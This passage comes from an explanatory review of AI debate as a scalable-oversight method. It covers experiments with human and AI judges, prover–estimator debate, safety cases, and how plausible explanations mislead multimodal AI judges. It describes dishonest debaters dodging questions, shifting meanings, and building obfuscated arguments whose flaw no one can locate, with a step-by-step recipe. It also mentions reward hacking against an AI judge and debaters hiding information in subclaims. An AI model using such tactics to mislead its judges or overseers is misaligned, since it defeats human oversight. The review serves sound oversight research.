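| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | None | 76% | Consultancy: 54% |

(The single-turn figures are ranges over the three groups of questions. The two-turn figures are for the weaker incentive to abstain, and count abstentions as not correct.)

These results are compatible, because debate can beat an adviser who is often wrong and still add nothing to well-chosen extracts. Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which the models could only quote, and AI judges did better with these than with debates that combined quotations and arguments. Prose made it easier to defend the wrong answer, but the researchers kept it because people find it more natural to read. The AI judges' results suggest that Ought's quotation-only rule was better than Ought's own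 error analysis indicated, although Khan and colleagues applied the rule to both sides and did not test it on human judges who could not see the story.

### How much the hidden text explains

A judge who knows nothing about a story will improve after seeing almost any relevant part of it. Khan and colleagues measured a baseline by giving judges only the question and the two answers. Human judges were right 60% of the time at baseline, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. So 18 of the 28 points gained came from a single adviser with access to the story, and the other 10 came from adding a second debater. This split is rough because the 60% comes from a different batch of questions. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%, so most of their improvement came from the second debater. Models that could read the whole story reached 92.5%.

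Judges in Michael and colleagues' study did better after debates than after consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%), so the quantity of text revealed cannot be the full explanation. It probably matters more that someone always argues for the right answer in a debate, while in a consultancy this happens only half the time. But that advantage doesn't require rebuttals, since two advisers who never read each other's arguments would also provide it.

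Some direct evidence suggests that rebuttals add little further benefit. In Khan and colleagues' format, the debaters write their opening arguments simultaneously, so rebuttal can begin only in the second round. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became significantly less accurate after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports that judges were as accurate with one turn, which allows no rebuttal, as with two.

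The same work suggests that an opponent can be useful without rebutting anything. In the one-turn version, the judge reads two independent arguments, written either by models trained to win debates or by models trained as consultants. The debate-trained models led judges to the right answer more often, apparently because competing during training had made their opening arguments more informative.

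People may get more out of rebuttals than AI judges do. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% would have found more than three rounds useful. But 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues sorted their human judges' mistakes by cause, much as Michael and colleagues had done.

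| Cause | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Correct debater did not properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear point | 38% | 25% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | not applicable |
| Correct answer hard to demonstrate with quotations | not listed | 26% |
| Correct answer only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

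Poor choice of quotations was the most common cause of error with model debaters, although it was among the least common causes of false positives in Ought's experiment. Often the story contained a line that plainly disproved the opponent's claim, but the model never used it, or it repeated a quotation from an earlier round. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 35% of the text that GPT-4 debaters quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for people. Khan and colleagues' percentages may rest on fewer failures than they seem to, because several judges assessed each of only 47 questions and one badly argued question could produce several errors.

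In a consultancy, there is no opponent to supply missing context. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. The consultant could quote accurately while avoiding the damaging passages. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and received none couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the consultant was hiding it. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can solve this problem, but only by picking the right passage, which the debater arguing for the correct answer often failed to do.

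Khan and colleagues found that choosing the best of many candidate arguments made debaters more persuasive. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Having a model criticise a draft argument so that the debater could revise it worked less well than picking the best of many drafts. Khan and colleagues suspect that models are worse at writing useful criticisms than at recognising good arguments. If so, the same weakness would affect their rebuttals.

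However, selection doesn't fully account for the better results with AI debaters. Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 argued. In Khan and colleagues' first trial, which used the same version of GPT-4 without selecting among candidates, debate already did better than consultancy. The two studies gave the models different instructions and used different questions. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, which are presumably harder to settle with one good quotation.

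Other remedies focus on the judge. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a third of the debates that judges got wrong had ended either after a single round or immediately after the judge switched sides, so the debater with the correct answer had no chance to respond. They suggest requiring another round in both situations. Khan and colleagues found that weighting several judges' answers by confidence raised human accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They also considered discarding every judgment made with less than 75% confidence. In debates where the judge asked no questions, this left answers to 65% of the debated questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. Weighting and discarding judgments both reduce the damage from a bad rebuttal, though they don't improve the rebuttals themselves.

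### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject that people have strong feelings about, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. It used 121 factual claims about COVID-19, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge gave an answer, had three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The models received reference sources and had to cite them.

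| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Because these judges gave answers beforehand, the experiment shows how much debate changed their accuracy. Debate improved it by about seven points in both groups, much less than in the experiments with hidden stories. Mainstream judges ended up 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptics, the final gap was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and 2.7 points of it existed before the debates and consultancies began.

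Much of debate's benefit came from protecting true beliefs. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge kept it only 49% of the time. Among mainstream judges, 22.9% of consultancy sessions moved the judge from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. An opponent seems to be good at stopping a false argument from persuading the judge. Correcting a false belief was harder. Of the judges who began wrong and at least 70% confident, debate corrected a third and consultancy 42%, though there were too few of these judges to show a real difference.

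The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so their general beliefs about COVID-19 had little effect on how well they judged these particular claims. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of prejudice than the choice of topic suggests. Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges assess the claims. Those told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for those without a persona. The researchers also tested AI judges on claims about climate change to see whether the findings extended beyond COVID-19.

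### Looking for the crux together

Each debater in these experiments had to defend an assigned answer to the end. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dropped that requirement. Its questions come from GPQA, SuperGPQA and HLE, three collections of expert-level exam questions. The judge sees the same question as the models advising it but is less capable than they are. The setup has no hidden passage or verified quotes.

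The method begins with two models that have given different answers, one of them correct. In each turn, both models:

1. read the other's last argument and identify the crux, meaning the premise, inference or subquestion on which the disagreement depends;
2. reconsider how likely each answer is to be right;
3. keep their answer or adopt the other's, and explain why.

In disagreement resolution, the discussion stops when the two models agree or run out of turns, and the judge then reads the transcript and answers. In the debate used for comparison, neither model could change its answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate.

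Guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so on average the debates did not help the judges. Jiang and colleagues argue that hidden-text experiments make debate look better than it is, because spotting an inconsistency is easier than following expert reasoning in an unfamiliar field. Without verified quotes, a weak judge also had no part of an argument they could simply trust.

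The improvement after disagreement resolution may have little to do with better judging. Let *A* be the share of questions on which the models end up agreeing on the correct answer, *D* the share on which they stay divided, and *q* the judge's accuracy when they are divided. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, so

accuracy ≈ *A* + *D* × *q*

In the debates, *A* is zero and *D* is 100%, so accuracy equals *q*. Suppose, with invented figures, that two cooperating models agree on the correct answer 45% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time and disagree the remaining 35% of the time. A judge who tosses a coin whenever they disagree would score 45% + 17.5% = 62.5%. This is close to the experimental result, even though the judge only guesses. Jiang and colleagues conclude similarly from their own theory that when the models usually agree,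 the result depends mainly on them and only slightly on the judge.

It is therefore hard to blame adversarial rebuttal itself. The comparison debate forced a model that had realised its mistake to keep attacking the correct answer, which reliably produces bad rebuttals. Other adversarial designs don't require this. OpenAI's 2019 rules let a debater concede an objection, and the critic in a proposer–critic debate may agree with the proposer. A fairer test would compare disagreement resolution with a debate in which either side could concede. Another useful test would have the models look for the crux without letting them switch, which would show whether finding it helps the judge.

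Disagreement resolution also depends on honest participants. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would harm both methods in similar ways. But their own method seems more vulnerable than debate. If a dishonest model persuades an honest one to adopt the wrong answer, the judge sees two experts agree and will almost certainly accept it, whereas under the debate rules the honest model would still be objecting.

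Jiang and colleagues prove that their method beats debate for weak judges if the models are well calibrated. But their measure of calibration compares a model's confidence with the answer it chooses, not with the correct answer, so a model that was certain of a wrong answer and stuck to it would get a perfect score.

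## Flaws that neither side can locate

Unlike most debates about a story, the physics debates at OpenAI in 2019 had no decisive passage for somebody to find. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a worse answer by any means available. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. They set this target because they thought honesty should have a clear, systematic advantage, which a small statistical edge over a baseline would not show.

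### How dishonest debaters escaped

The early debates were free-form and didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. A dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and debaters mostly repeated their best points.

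Dishonest debaters could also break the problem down in a way that led to the wrong answer, even if each of their claims was true. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking this breakdown than when they presented their own case. The new rules therefore had both sides present their cases at the same time and then attack each other's.

The rule that whoever won the last round won the debate was meant to keep debaters from gaining by changing the subject. But dishonest debaters found ways around it, and the researchers kept adding rules. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists several of them.

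| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| A debater makes true claims that together suggest something false | Each round includes the question of which answer the claims support, so the opponent can attack the implication |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question and the debate never ends | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of their score |
| A debater claims 99.99% certainty when the right figure is 98% | The debaters' probabilities earn a score, and nobody simply wins or loses |
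| Two claims cannot both be true, but the honest debater doesn't know which is false | Debaters estimate the second claim on the assumption that the first is true |

The rule about certainty matters because a judge who only picked the better answer would prefer the overconfident debater 98 times in 100. With a suitable scoring rule, that debater gains a little in those 98 cases and loses heavily in the other two.

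### Cross-examination

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In another problem, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill, because the air no longer takes up room below the surface. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase.

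Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could defend it by choosing a meaning that made it correct. The honest debater could try to explain the change in meaning, but arguments were limited to 250 characters, and the explanation didn't work reliably.

Cross-examination lets a debater put a question to an earlier copy of the opponent, made just after the opponent wrote the statement in question. The copy doesn't know which step will later come under attack, so it can't pick whichever meaning is convenient. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air:

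- If the copy says that it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference that the water spills over.
- If the copy says that it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases.
- If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time. A debater can ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can quote the refusal too.

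AI models can easily be saved and copied, but human debaters can't, so they needed substitutes. One was to return to the earlier round and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. Another was to bring in a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. It improves a rebuttal by settling what the rebuttal is about, but the honest debater still has to know which step fails once that step's meaning is settled.

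### An argument with one bad step

No rule prevented dishonest debaters from making a long argument that failed because of a few bad steps neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere and that any given step has a 1% chance of containing it. The dishonest debater can make the same claim about a second argument that has 100 sound steps and a true conclusion. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, one debater defending it, and another who says it contains an error but cannot locate it.

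A judge who checks one random step of the flawed argument finds the error 1% of the time. Otherwise the step is fine, as every step of the sound argument is. If half of such arguments are flawed and every step the judge checks is fine, the chance that the argument is flawed falls only to 49.7% after one step, to 33% after 50 and to 9% after 90. A judge with time to check 90 steps hardly needs a debate, because at that point, Barnes and Christiano say, both debaters could simply write out their whole arguments for a checker to read.

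Even checking the right step may not be enough. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison, the two sides' probabilities for the final steps never differed by more than about 100% versus 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a step, which they thought was probably unreasonable. (The judges in Ought's film-review experiment disagreed widely about steps a few lines long.)

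A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, pick a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

1. *A*
2. If *A*, then *F*

Suppose a debater defends a false claim *F* with two assertions, *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Together they prove *F*, so exactly one of them must be wrong: the second if *A* is true, or the first if *A* is false. (In logic, "if *A*, then *F*" counts as true whenever *A* is false.) Nobody knows whether *A* is true, so nobody knows which assertion to attack. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. Each true assertion is replaced by two true ones, and the false assertion by one true and one false. After seven rounds, the argument has 128 steps, and each is equally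 likely to be the false one.

In physics, the method is less exact. The debater looks for subclaims that an honest person might make and that have about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. After enough of these, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

### Why a better rebuttal does not help

A rebutter can replace a poor quotation or clarify a point the judge misunderstood, but can't fix "There is an error somewhere, and I don't know where" in the same way. That rebuttal is already clear, relevant and true. It fails because it doesn't give the error's location, which the rebutter doesn't know. If the judge always accepts it, a dishonest debater can defeat any long argument for a true claim, which produces false negatives. If the judge always rejects it, obfuscated arguments succeed, which produces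 false positives. OpenAI's rules had the second problem, because an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

The honest debater could present a separate argument for the right answer, but the dishonest debater can claim that this argument also contains an error. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a huge number that is the product of two unknown primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number has factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none smaller than some number *X* and none larger. The honest debater would have to factor the number to say which half of that claim is wrong, and RSA encryption is secure only because such factoring is infeasible. The honest debater can prove that the standard test works, but the dishonest debater replies that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

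Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a real judge. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof should be much easier than factoring the number, so the failure to find one is evidence that the proof is correct. They saw no comparable difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments.

One commenter on their post suggested debating whether an argument was the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, and a feeling that an approach "will make things messy" is hard to defend to a judge. Another commenter suggested each side write out its full argument first, so the opponent could quote any passage that lacked support. This works only when the full argument is short enough to write down.

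### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the rebutter has to do. The opponent, whom they call the estimator, states how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The side making the argument, the prover, then has to say where those probabilities are wrong. The protocol, as revised in July 2026, works as follows:

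1. The prover says whether the claim under test is true. The estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. Three subclaims have eight combinations.
4. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the claim that the prover has just split. If the new estimate differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover earns an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount. A prover who said "about right" earns nothing.
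5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge, the judge decides whether it is true. The prover again earns or loses according to how far the estimate was from the verdict, and in which direction.

In some of these steps, the actual rules draw a random outcome from the estimator's probabilities, so the amounts here are averages. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small opening reward proportional to the probability the estimator gave the prover's answer. The stakes grow each round, so the final comparison with the human verdict counts most.

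Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer. Finding a bug by reading is hard, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there.

### Why the estimator need not find the flaw

In another version of the false 100-step argument, the prover presents all the steps as subclaims at once. The estimator correctly gives the conclusion a probability of 0%. It gives each step a 99% chance of being true, on the assumption that exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. These estimates are consistent, because an argument with exactly one bad step always fails. The prover earns nothing from the comparison between them and receives no opening payment.

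The prover now has to pick a step and say whether 99% is too high or too low. Suppose it says "too low". In 99 cases out of 100, the judge finds that the step is true and the prover earns 0.01. In the remaining case, the step is false and the prover loses 0.99. On average, the prover earns

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns nothing on average. The estimator has expressed "there is an error somewhere" as a set of numbers, and a prover who doesn't know where the error is can't expect to gain by disputing them.

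Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for any strategy a dishonest prover follows, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, and which needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. Their proof describes a procedure that improves the estimates until the prover can find nothing wrong with them. Nobody could run this procedure, because each improvement requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would still have to find one.

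The required computing power also grows quickly with *q*, the number of subclaims in each split. The bound contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so a real debate would have to split a 100-step argument over several rounds.

### Which true arguments survive

An honest prover can win only with an argument that doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this condition, which they call stability, as follows. Start with the correct answers to the subclaims and change some of them at random, in any pattern, as long as no individual answer has more than a probability ε of changing. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such pattern,

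P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

(The first version of their paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers found and fixed it.)

Any split into *q* subclaims meets this condition if ρ is as large as *q*, but the condition is useful only when ρ is much smaller. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. Reversing the majority would take 17 mistaken studies among those 66. If 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are wrong, each of the 66 has a 26% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to change. No other pattern of errors changes the conclusion more efficiently, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

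If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single mistake among them reverses the majority. Each of those 50 then needs only a 2% chance of being the mistaken one, and ρ is 50. For a sound argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100.

Suppose the rules assume that ρ is 4 and the debate has one split. The opening payment is worth up to 1/16, the comparison between estimates up to 1/4, and the comparison with the judge's verdict up to 1. An honest prover who faces an honest estimator earns the full 1/16.

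Suppose the estimator lies and gives the true claim about the 66 studies a probability of 0%. If it then tells the truth about the individual studies, the contradiction earns the prover 1/4. If it instead keeps its estimates consistent with the lie, its estimate for at least one study must be wrong by 26 percentage points or more. The prover picks that study and earns at least 0.26 from the judge's verdict. Either way, the estimator does worse than if it had been honest.

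When the 100-step argument is sound, the estimator can lie with little penalty. It gives the conclusion 0% and each step 99%, exactly as it did when the argument was false. The prover picks any step, the judge confirms it, and the prover earns 0.01, well below the 0.06 that honesty should bring. Splitting the argument into halves doesn't help, because each split has a ρ of only 2 but seven rounds of splitting multiply to 128.

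Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. The protocol guards against accepting false claims, but it can reject a true claim when the only available argument for it is fragile. The honest prover must also know the answers to its own subclaims, which rules out an expert who is right but can't say why. The protection against false claims holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

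### Objections on the Alignment Forum

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the first version of *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Beth Barnes praised the technical work there but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She had originally asked how to distinguish such arguments from sound ones that look the same, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading.

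Geoffrey Irving agreed with her, adding that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau was less sure and suggested that the result should matter to the many people who hadn't realised that obfuscation can keep true claims from being accepted without letting false ones through. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way, and that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post.

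Both positions seem right, and the protocol's practical value depends on how many true claims have a stable argument. Barnes thought her honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open whether a human judge can tell that the evidence is independent. When Thomas Kwa asked which claims might have no stable argument, Barnes gave the example of a proof in which every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, leaving debate for less exact claims.

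A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two sides with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model, and that it would not hold for a much stronger prover. In the 100-step example, a prover that knew which step was false could pick it, say that 99% was too high and earn 0.99, even though its own conclusion was false.

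Charlie Steiner suggested that judges might be biased, for example by rating any negative-sounding claim as improbable. Since the prover writes and selects the subclaims, it could force the estimator to contradict either the judge or itself. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He said a systematic bias could spoil the result even if people judged every branch of the argument, although some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of error.

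### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the opponent a simpler job. The prover lists the subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in those answers, and if the result exceeds the agreed limit ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the end, a person checks the prover's last answer.

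Suppose the prover says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, but only 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 are then false, and a random pick has at least a 26% chance of finding one. If the prover says that 50 studies support the drug, the opponent objects that the argument is too fragile. Like "there is an error somewhere", this objection locates no flaw. But anyone can verify it by looking at the structure of the argument, so a dishonest opponent can't raise it against a stable one. (It can still defeat a true claim if the prover has no sturdier argument available.)

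If a false claim goes through *d* splits, a single debate catches it with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ at 4 and three splits, that is 1 in 64, and 147 debates would catch it at least 90% of the time. If each split has 99 subclaims, a judge would otherwise have to check 970,299 final claims. The guarantee applies to each question separately, unlike the averages in prover–estimator debate. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

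Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking people questions. In this example, a judge and an honest opponent working together would need at least 52 answers to be right at least 90% of the time. With a fragile argument, they would need nearly as many answers as there are steps. Another protocol could avoid this limit only by using further knowledge of how human judgments fit together.

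### Tests with language models

The theory describes what ideal players would do, and evidence from real models is scarce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), another theoretical paper, lists experiments with language models among its open problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play the prover and the estimator. The claims tested were answers to questions about long passages from QuALITY, and larger language models took the place of the human judge.

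The training mostly failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In one transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator's guesses stayed close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better than the original one-billion-parameter model, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

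Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn. Their experiment can't separate this from simpler explanations, because the incentives have little effect if the prover can't write a relevant subclaim. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge models' verdicts instead of the game's payoffs. They don't regard their results as a refutation of the theory. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol handles obfuscation.

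Debate training in general has produced better results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training models on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. When a single model trained alone, the judge's ratings kept rising while the model's true accuracy peaked early and then fell, a sign that it was learning to get high ratings from the judge. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem.

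### What the safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI system trained through debate. As Guan and Hou describe it, the plan is to fine-tune an existing language model through a debate process that meets the requirements of the theory. The case for trusting the model would depend partly on proofs like those for prover–estimator debate and partly on evidence that real training produces the behaviour the proofs describe. If stable arguments were rare, training could penalise the model for correct answers that it couldn't defend with a stable argument. If the estimator never learned to give good probabilities, we could infer little about the trained model from the proofs.

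The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques". Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise say it has many more holes to fill, including two that their protocol leaves open: systematic errors in human judgments and debaters who hide information in their subclaims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases on broader grounds. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have tended to write theirs to justify deploying a system that already exists.

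## How judges respond to weak but plausible arguments

Debate works only if reading arguments makes a judge better at telling true claims from false ones. Experimenters can't tell from ordinary debates whether this happens, because true claims often come with better arguments. They can separate the effect of the argument from the truth of the claim by keeping an answer fixed and changing only the argument for it. If judges then accept a wrong answer more often, the argument is the likely reason.

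### The same answer with and without an explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called JUPE to test 14 AI judges that process both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, then rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions covered medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 main questions and got 96 wrong, none of them deliberately.

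Judges assessed each answer twice, once alone and once with a plain explanation of 80 to 100 words that GPT-5.4 mini wrote to justify it. One explanation was that Pakistan's line ends lowest on a chart and Ethiopia's ends just above it, so Ethiopia has the second-lowest value. The judge could check this against the chart, which was shown both times.

Without explanations, judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With plain explanations, they rejected 29.7%. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added. Generic text unrelated to the question reversed only 10% of these verdicts.

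Explanations rewritten to be persuasive worked no better than plain ones, and judges still rejected 29.9% of the wrong answers. More rhetorical explanations were also no more effective than less rhetorical ones, so filtering out rhetoric would probably do little to protect these judges. But a bad enough argument can hurt the answer it supports. When correct answers came with an explanation from a different question, judges rejected 30.7 percentage points more of them.

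### Criterion and discriminability

Cai and colleagues analysed these changes with signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying yes-or-no judgments. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of how correct it is, and that the judge accepts any answer whose impression is above a threshold. An explanation might lower this threshold, which is measured by the decision criterion, *c*. Or it might make correct answers easier to tell from wrong ones, which is measured by discriminability, *d*′, the distance between the typical impressions of correct and wrong answers.

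Let *F* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *T* the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Then

*c* = ½ [*z*(*F*) + *z*(*T*)]

*d*′ = *z*(*F*) − *z*(*T*)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A lower *c* means the judge accepts answers more readily. If *d*′ is zero, the judge rejects correct and wrong answers equally often.

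| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *F*, wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| *T*, correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| *z*(*F*) | −0.192 | −0.533 |
| *z*(*T*) | −0.729 | −1.146 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.46 | −0.84 |
| Discriminability, *d*′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The criterion drops by 0.38, while discriminability rises by less than 0.08. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge before averaging and found a similar drop of 0.39 in the criterion and no clear change in discriminability. The explanations made judges more willing to accept answers in general, but not clearly better at telling which were right.

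### Why accuracy hides the change

With plain explanations, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and 9 more of the 84 correct ones. These changes nearly cancel out, so accuracy fell only from 58.3% to just under 57%.

Accuracy can even rise while judges accept more wrong answers. Suppose 80% of the answers are correct and judges reject correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Explanations would then raise accuracy from 70% to 76%, but they would also raise the share of wrong answers that judges accept from 58% to 70%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped.

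Judges also varied widely around these averages. The eight open-source models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often when they saw explanations. Four of the six proprietary models had smaller drops, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so more reasoning might have helped. Reasoning before rating helped six of the open-source models only slightly. Explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 without reasoning.

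Persuasive explanations swayed judges even on easy questions. On 70 questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time by themselves, these explanations lowered the rate at which they rejected deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Judges may be more vulnerable when they can't see the evidence, as in debates about hidden stories. When 11 of the models were given blank images, plain explanations lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers by 23 points, compared with 17 when they saw the real images. But judges without images rejected more answers to begin with, which left more room for a drop.

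### Warning the judge

Cai and colleagues tested five remedies on ten of the judges, using persuasive explanations. Each remedy was a single sentence added to the instructions.

| What the judge received | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
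| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The best remedy, asking judges to be conservative, recovered 6 of the 16 points lost. About three-quarters of that gain came from two small models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, which also rejected about 15 points more of the correct answers. The instruction seems mainly to have again raised the threshold for accepting an answer. Summarising didn't help on average, which is a concern because some judges in proposer–critic debates summarise the critic's argument instead of checking it.

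### Arguments against an answer

JUPE tests only explanations that support an answer, so applying its results to rebuttals is an inference. If a plausible rebuttal raised the criterion by as much as a plausible explanation lowers it, and discriminability stayed the same, judges would reject more wrong answers (57% instead of 42%) but also more correct ones (36% instead of 23%).

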